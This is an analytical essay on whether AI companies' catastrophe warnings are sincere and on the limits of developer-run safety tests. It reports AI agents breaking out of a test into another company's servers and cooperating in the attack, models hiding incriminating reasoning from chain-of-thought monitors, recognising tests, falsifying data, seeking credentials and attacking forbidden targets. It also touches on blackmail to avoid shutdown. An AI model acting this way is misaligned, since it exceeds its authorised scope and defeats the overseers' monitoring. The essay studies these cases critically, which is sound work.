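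A company that used fear to advertise would describe dangers that make its product look impressive, such as superhuman intelligence, and leave out those that make it look faulty. Anthropic has publicised both kinds. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems or conceals what it is doing may be powerful, but it is hard to sell to customers such as banks. The Fast Company columnist thinks the warnings are hurting the companies' brands, and notes that Apple didn't launch the iPhone by dwelling on its possible effects on attention spans.

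Others think the warnings distract people from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in an Associated Press report that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers such as military AI that already helps to kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 27 September 2026). Atal Ahmadzai adds that companies escape blame when they describe AI as going rogue (*Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmadzai complains that AI companies stressed the agents' autonomy when they should have been explaining their own flawed protocols and excessive ambition.

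That criticism of the wording is fair. But if the warnings were mainly meant to distract from present harms, companies would keep quiet about those harms. Anthropic instead disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This is only weak evidence against the distraction explanation, because blocked attempts make a company look vigilant. A better test is whether companies publish research on harms they failed to prevent, and Strauss and colleagues found that they publish little of it.

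The charge of regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, is more complicated. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest AI companies are building a moat around themselves and "using the safety as the reason". Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. They wanted to set their own terms for audits and choose their auditors. (Stosz now works for an organisation that does such evaluations, so he has a stake in who the auditors are.)

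On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site Hot Air, government agencies or organisations they license would have to test new models, and the government could block a dangerous model's release and its use inside the company. This goes well beyond letting companies choose their own auditors. Hot Air replies that the auditors would come from a network of people with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

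If Anthropic wanted to capture its regulators, it might ask for weaker rules in private than in public. A draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress leaked during the autumn, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. The bill supports the charge of regulatory capture in one sense, because weak rules could help Anthropic by heading off strict ones. But most people who make the charge mean that Anthropic wants rules that would crush its smaller competitors, and the bill counts against that version because weak rules would do little to achieve that.

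Rolfes also thought that the companies were courting investors before selling shares. Anthropic had announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and OpenAI did the same a week later (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). If the warnings were meant for investors, they should have been strongest in the prospectus and faded once the shares were sold. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by thezvi, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Amodei then published his second essay, so the warnings did not fade after the sale either.

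The continued warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because the founders still stand to gain a great deal from a high share price. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, which comes to about $1.9 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values their remaining stake at roughly $150 billion.

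The success of the sale doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings. The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, so the warnings can't have frightened many buyers away. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a public purpose, and before the sale Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value it less.

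Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that AI companies want a slowdown because they can no longer afford the race. This explanation fits Anthropic poorly. According to thezvi, the company had about $131 billion in hand in June and has promised around $450 billion to cloud providers, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. It would still owe that money if progress slowed, though a slowdown might spare it from signing more contracts.

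The remaining explanation, which is compatible with all the others, is that the people giving the warnings believe them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, a company that believes its warnings and one interested only in profit would say many of the same things.

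### Alexander's three arguments

The blogger Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the cynical explanations are clearly false. He first argues that experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. He cites a survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio began warning about it the same year.

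These examples show that people can fear AI without having a company's motives. They don't show that outsiders worry as much as insiders, because Alexander gives no comparable figure for company staff. Some of his outsiders are former insiders, such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. People who were already worried may have been more likely to join OpenAI's safety team, so their agreement with former colleagues is not fully independent.

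Even if Alexander is right about outsiders, a company could cynically repeat what others honestly believe, and this would be easier if respected scientists agreed. The first argument therefore makes the companies' warnings less important but no more trustworthy. Someone persuaded by Hinton and the survey could ignore every statement from Anthropic and OpenAI and remain almost as worried.

Hot Air's complaint about Anthropic's network is at most a partial answer to this argument. It describes the whole field of AI safety as the creation of Amodei and his associates, which could be a reason to doubt some evaluators but poorly explains the views of Hinton or of 1,580 conference authors. Alexander's own evidence also shows that a group of people was already worried about AI when Amodei joined their debates.

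That evidence is part of his second argument, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race in which companies would neglect it. He hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

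A share sale in 2026 can hardly explain statements made in 2013. Amodei also still proposes much the same remedy, which is for companies and countries to coordinate. Altman's remedy has changed more. In an interview from OpenAI's launch in 2015, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he worried about a single, immensely powerful AI that "goes off the rails", but he expected safety to come from having many AIs, which would restrain the occasional bad one. His early worry is good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, but no evidence that he would support audits and limits on access if they didn't suit OpenAI.

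A company's most worried leader also does not represent everyone in it. Hedley recalled that when he presented the coalition plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise money and win. Alexander describes years of conflict in which Amodei's faction usually lost to Brockman's. This conflict suggests that Amodei was sincere, but it makes it harder to say what OpenAI believed as an organisation. When a company issues a warning, its scientists may mean it while its sales staff approve it for other reasons.

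A long record of warning about AI helps answer the charge of cynicism, but it also makes each new warning weaker evidence of danger. Someone who has warned since 2013, when no system was remotely dangerous, might well be warning today whether or not the latest systems are dangerous. Suppose he would warn with a probability of 0.95 if they are and 0.85 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so his warning raises a 10% probability of danger to only about 11%. A change in what he says is more informative. For example, if he has never attached a deadline to a prediction and now gives one of six to twelve months, that suggests he has seen something new, or at least thinks he has.

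The same reasoning should apply to people who aren't worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses existential risk, and Alexander remarks that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun dismissed the risk for years before he founded the company. He worked for Meta during most of that time, so his earlier statements are less clearly free of commercial interests than Amodei's were in 2013. Still, anyone who excuses Amodei's present interests because of his earlier statements should give LeCun some of the same credit.

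Alexander's third argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warnings can certainly hurt the companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that some investors were nervous about public hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by Congress. Warnings of catastrophe could easily increase the hostility and make a crackdown more likely. An industry that wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to tell the United Nations that its products might endanger humanity.

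However, a strategy that is bad for an industry can still tempt each company in it. Suppose there are ten AI companies, and each warning costs the industry $10 billion in lost goodwill, or $1 billion per company. If issuing a warning makes a company look careful and wins it $3 billion of its rivals' business, it gains $2 billion overall. If all ten issue one, none wins business from the others and each loses $10 billion. Fast Company's remark that the big AI brands seem to be trying to out-warn each other is consistent with this. So the third argument works well against the claim that the whole industry is conspiring, but much less well against the claim that a single company uses safety to compete.

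Critics can also accept all three arguments and keep their main complaint. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic of using fear to promote its share sale and says that people who fear AI want to become its permanent gatekeepers, yet it grants that most of these people are sincere. A company that sincerely considers its competitors reckless has an honest reason to want them shut out, and the resulting rules might harm competition as much as if the company had been lying. Alexander's evidence about sincerity is relevant to whether we should believe the warnings, but it can't show whether we should adopt the laws that the companies propose.

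### Whether believers would stop

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less careful manufacturers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy humanity, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money.

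The comparison with Ford is incomplete because other companies would still build powerful AI if Anthropic stopped, whereas a truck that caught fire would no longer burn anybody if Ford stopped selling it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic thought safety research required building advanced models, because one can't learn to control a deceptive system without having one to study. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was training a version of Claude to lie, to find out whether the usual training methods would make it stop.

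Suppose a company thinks the probability of extinction is 20% if it leaves the race. If it stays, its safety research will lower this by 3 percentage points, but the extra competition will raise it by 1. It should stay, because the risk would be 18%. If competition would add 4 points instead, the risk would be 21% and it should leave. Nobody can measure either effect, and people who own billions of dollars of shares have a reason to prefer the estimates that favour staying. The students in Babcock's experiments misjudged a lawsuit in their own favour with much less at stake.

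People who take the danger seriously disagree about this choice. In "Against SURA" (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), Alexander argues that careful companies and their staff needn't stop by themselves. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that without one we are safer if the careful companies reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) finds the plan practically identical to the cruder view that America should race ahead and dominate, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good guys accelerate to build powerful AI before the bad guys do.

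These replies question the companies' judgement more than their honesty. Newport's argument depends on companies that believe in the danger being very unlikely to keep building. If every unbelieving company would keep building but only one believing company in ten would, then seeing a company build lowers the probability that it believes in the danger from 50% to 9%. If nine believing companies in ten would keep building, the probability falls only to 47%.

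One of Newport's readers gave a reason to prefer the higher figure. Fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, and continued because it was profitable. AI companies are more open about the danger, but both cases fit a possibility that Newport's dilemma leaves out, which is that people can believe their work is dangerous and still do it for the money.

### What the companies have given up

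Companies' decisions to spend or forgo money should be stronger evidence than essays. When the Associated Press asked about motive, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The next day Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend).

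Outsiders can't easily work out what these sacrifices cost, so it is hard to say whether an insincere company would have made them too. Anthropic's existing models keep selling during a six-week delay, so the delay costs it only the business it loses by releasing the next model late. That might be billions of dollars if a rival gets ahead in the meantime, or very little if the rival is pausing too. For comparison, Anthropic's total revenue over six weeks is nearly $8 billion, based on the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026.

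OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve Astra are good evidence that it fears accidents and brief losses of control, but much weaker evidence that it fears extinction. A company that thought extinction was a fantasy might have done the same after the break-in at Hugging Face, because an agent that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits and investigations, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions.

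Anthropic's promises also have limits. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company told investors that it would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but that any broader slowdown had to cover the whole industry. It also described using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The six-week delay goes a little further than the prospectus because Anthropic acted alone, but it is a small departure from a plan to move fast.

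Companies' conduct also includes how they divide their resources. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That sounds low for a company that mentions extinction to its shareholders, but it doesn't prove indifference, because some safety work needs more thought than computing power. Repeated measurements would be more useful, because a company ought to raise the share as its fear grows and would have little reason to if it only talked about fear.

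### People who left

Employees who resign often give up money, which makes their motives easier to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported it, so he did not lose the money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before its shares began trading, and probably gave up millions. He said that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

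The explanations based on company profit don't fit these people. Someone who wanted to raise the value of Anthropic's shares would have kept their own. A person might give up money for attention or the approval of friends, but a few million dollars is a lot to give up, and most of those who resign don't become famous. It is reasonable to conclude that they meant what they said.

The number of resignations is poor evidence of whether the former staff are right. Alexander says there have been dozens of departures like these, but Anthropic alone employs about 5,300 people. The thousands who stayed are not evidence of safety either, because some of them share Coxon's fears and think they can do more good inside the company. The departures also influence each other. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before Coxon resigned, so their warnings are not entirely independent.

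Former employees can add more when they describe facts that outsiders didn't know, such as a failed test or a warning that managers ignored. Others can then check these facts against records or with colleagues. Kokotajlo's estimate that there is about an 80% chance of AI killing everyone can't be checked this way. His sacrifice shows that he holds the estimate sincerely, but it doesn't help us judge whether 80% is more accurate than 8%.

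How AI companies treat their staff may reveal something about the companies' motives. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that if companies were using existential risk for marketing or regulatory capture, they wouldn't discourage employees from discussing it, and the most worried employees wouldn't have to resign to speak. This argument has some force, but companies usually want to control their advertising. Saying that its technology is powerful and that it is careful with it might help a company sell shares, while saying that it is gambling with people's lives might not.

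Not all worried employees have to leave. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The State of AI quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%, and as admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This hardly seems like good marketing, since the company's main claim to its customers' trust is that it takes care of this problem. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did by speaking out, but he spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

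Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that all the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that has built up to do something about AI. He therefore agrees with the critics that the companies' warnings are at least partly strategic, but unlike them, he thinks the danger is extreme. If he is right, governments could make a mistake by dismissing the danger because the companies have selfish reasons to mention it, or by taking it seriously but letting the companies decide what to do about it.

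### What Anthropic told its shareholders

When a company sells shares to the American public, investors can sue it, its directors and its underwriters if the prospectus contains a misleading statement or leaves out something important. The State of AI observes that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence to itself until it had to describe the risk in such a document. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is the clearest example so far of this kind of disclosure by a frontier developer. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed its shares in June, but most of its business is outside AI. OpenAI's draft prospectus remains confidential, and the company doesn't plan to sell shares until 2027.

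Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The length means little, since lawyers add risks freely to protect their clients from lawsuits. The mention of extinction is weaker evidence than it first seems for the same reason. A company loses almost nothing by including it, and could face claims that it misled investors if it left it out and later caused a catastrophe. Still, Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product could lead to human extinction. Ritter's remark that long lists of risks are normal doesn't explain why Anthropic included such a rare warning.

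The more specific passages deserve more weight. Anthropic said that its models may detect when they are being tested, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It said that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that nobody notices until after release, and that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. CBS News reports that it also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Each admission gives a buyer a reason to pay less. The admissions also weaken Anthropic's other claims, because a company that can't fully test its models can't offer much assurance that they are safe.

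None of these warnings includes a probability. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity, particularly if people misused it or let it operate with great autonomy. That statement is consistent with a chance of one in five or one in a million. Seven weeks earlier, the head of its alignment research had put the chance at more than one in ten, and shareholders might well have wanted to know whether the company agreed with him.

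The threat of a lawsuit makes Anthropic's prospectus more credible about accidents and misuse, but adds very little to the credibility of what it says about extinction. Investors could sue over losses from a cyberattack, a court judgment or a ban on a profitable product, which encourages Anthropic to be honest about those risks. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue and, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

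## Safety tests run or paid for by developers

A developer's tests are often the main evidence outsiders have about a particular model. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. But Anthropic admitted to investors that its ability to test its own models is limited.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the public, called Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had defined what counted as dangerous, designed and run most of the tests, used its own models to grade many of the results, and decided what to publish. Its interest in a favourable verdict could have affected each step, even if no one falsified any data.

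### From threshold to verdict

OpenAI's safety policy defines levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones that barely restrict its business. This rating is fairly credible, though, because it limited what OpenAI could sell. Before the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially get the most advanced cybersecurity features. The rating could also benefit OpenAI, however, by making Astra look impressive.

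Anthropic now relies less on fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the company's testing, says its February 2026 policy puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. The first model Anthropic assessed this way was Claude Mythos Preview, which did so well on many tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but this conclusion was partly a matter of judgement. Judgement may be better than a badly chosen threshold, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company has relaxed its standards.

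The developer also chooses which failures to test for. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking problems with an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this scenario, though it penalised cheating on other tasks. It also cautions that Astra's score of zero doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

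Tests based on an old model's failures will make its successor look safer by comparison than it is. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all scenarios, and one model's failures don't help to predict the other's. If a tester collects only scenarios that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one will fail 10%. The new model will look ten times safer, even though the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of Astra, some of which it built from prompts designed to defeat earlier models. It says that the earlier models' lower scores on those tests are therefore expected.

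Mistakes in running a test can also favour the developer, because people tend to look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical test 19 days after release because it had set the test up wrongly. There is no sign that the error was deliberate.

The last step is deciding what to publish, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra was flagged more often for trying to find passwords and other credentials. But it didn't add a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability until six days after release. The summary at the start of the system card mentions the limits that arise when a model recognises a test, but the otherwise very similar *Safety overview*, which more people are likely to read, leaves this out.

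A developer can also reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

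Verdicts can also depend on earlier verdicts. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to save work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason.

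### When models grade models

The claim that Astra is better aligned rests partly on a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step. An AI model imitated the software tools they needed. An AI monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 and Astra 34 times. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

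The difference could partly reflect what the monitor could detect. OpenAI says that it identified misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If Sol misbehaved 100 times, the monitor caught 73% of the cases. If it caught only half of Astra's, Astra misbehaved 68 times, an improvement of about a third instead of a half. If it caught only 34%, Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. Astra probably did improve, because several of the examples OpenAI describes involve plain actions, such as using a password without permission, which are harder to hide.

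OpenAI also had Sol judge how realistic the simulation was. Sol was shown pairs of records, one real and one simulated with Astra, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This is a useful check, but Astra might detect clues that Sol missed. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Excluding those tasks is a good way to deal with tests that a model openly recognises, but it doesn't deal with tests that a model recognises without writing so.

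Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor never misses such a plan and the tasks are typical, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI could make the whole comparison more convincing by asking outsiders to regrade a random sample of the records without knowing which model produced them.

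### The suspicion that tests exaggerate

Other critics suspect the opposite bias, that evaluators and developers stage alarming results or publicise them for effect. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, describes why they might. Frightening results attract press and social media attention, and a model that does something dangerous in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that does it in 50%. Developers also benefit, because a model that can scheme or help with hacking sounds capable. They can encourage such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in their system cards.

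Leicht's argument is about incentives, and he doesn't show that anyone has faked a result. The Astra card suggests another motive, which he doesn't discuss, in that dramatic failures by an old model help to advertise its replacement. The card's most alarming percentages are for Sol, the model that Astra was about to replace. In one test, OpenAI repeatedly revised a scenario until it drew out unwanted cooperation between AI agents. Sol followed improper instructions from a simulated message board in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol does such things in ordinary use.

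The best-known scientific criticism of alarming tests is "Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper compares research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she could have been signing about the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, later concluded from video recordings that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

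Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming repeats several of these mistakes. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what scheming is, and describes models in words that imply human motives. A control condition is the same test with one thing changed. For example, if a model blackmails an engineer who is about to shut it down, researchers should also run the scenario without the threat of shutdown. If the model blackmails the engineer just as often, a drive for self-preservation can't explain the blackmail.

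One reply is that a single well-documented anecdote is enough to show that a model can do something, and researchers need controls only to find out why it did so or how often it would. Leicht answers a related complaint, that the model misbehaved only because someone told it to. He says people also give models bad instructions in real life, and we presumably don't want to widely deploy models that are "one bad prompt away" from dangerous behaviour. But he also thinks people who worry about AI often make too much of such results, since the ability to do something harmful may simply come with greater general ability.

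More recent tests have included controls. The UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on unclear instructions, which fits overeagerness better than a hidden goal. But real instructions are often unclear, and two attacks despite a clearer prohibition are still a concern. Leicht calls this kind of ambiguity the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal. Stating which claim the result supports resolves it. The result is good evidence that accidents could happen and weak evidence of scheming.

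Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, ran a similar comparison. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

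### What outsiders found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK institute, which has no models to sell, tested Mythos separately. It reported that Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes it much harder to dismiss Anthropic's warning as advertising. But the institute didn't check Anthropic's count of flaws, and the simulated network had nobody defending it, so the test didn't show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended one.

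Astra did worse than Sol on the outside test, which readers could not have learned from the developer's verdict that Astra was "better aligned". The Next Web reported on 28 September that, in the institute's published results, Astra completed an attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The system card gives a lower rate for Astra, about 12% when the instructions were unclear, and its summary of the institute's findings has no figure for Sol. The two rates for Astra may come from different versions of the test. Greater skill, rather than greater willingness to attack, may explain part of the difference between Astra and Sol.

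Outsiders were also important after the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Even an honest developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI published its own account in August, and METR published an investigation the same day.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In the Astra card, OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and calls the break-in a more severe case. METR's findings are compatible with this, but they also show that hundreds of agents cooperated, which a description of a single overeager agent would miss. METR also thought the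 agents mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. This reading of their motives is less certain than METR's counts, for the reasons Summerfield and colleagues give. Nobody had set up the test to see whether agents would misbehave, so critics can't dismiss the incident as staged.

METR wasn't fully independent either, because the records of what the agents did belonged to OpenAI. Testing by a rival is also only partly independent. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models at least as well aligned as its own, and saw some worrying behaviour in two others. The praise is more credible than it would be from OpenAI, since Anthropic gains nothing by complimenting a competitor. But two companies that test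 each other might go easy on each other.

Independent checks seem to be rare in published research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, so the problem is more a lack of outside checking than a lack of candour.

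A safety test can be flawed even when it is run independently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results are of much use beyond the settings tested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications that criticise standard tests of AI. It cites work showing that models can be made to underperform deliberately, and that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The reviewers chose publications for being critical, so the review shows the variety of problems but not how common each one is.

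### Who chooses the examiner

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them access similar to an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, and later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provided for outside auditors. These commitments don't address the objection of Stosz, the former US testing official, who told the Associated Press that the companies would choose their own examiners. In the same report of 27 September, carried by the Los Angeles Times, Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK institute, said that AI testing has no universal standards like those for restaurants or aviation.

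A company that chooses its own evaluator can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an evaluator would pass a dangerous model 20% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. A pass from a randomly picked evaluator lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. But if the company can consult three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, so a published pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 5%. A company that has to name its evaluator in advance can't choose among reports, but it can still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

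Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and the two were already business partners, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, since an evaluator with other business at stake may lose much more than its fee if it publishes a harsh report.

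Control over publication matters as much as payment. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' fear is reasonable, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk that companies want to protect.

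By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

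Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the testers' access but overstates their independence, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't replace them with examiners it prefers.

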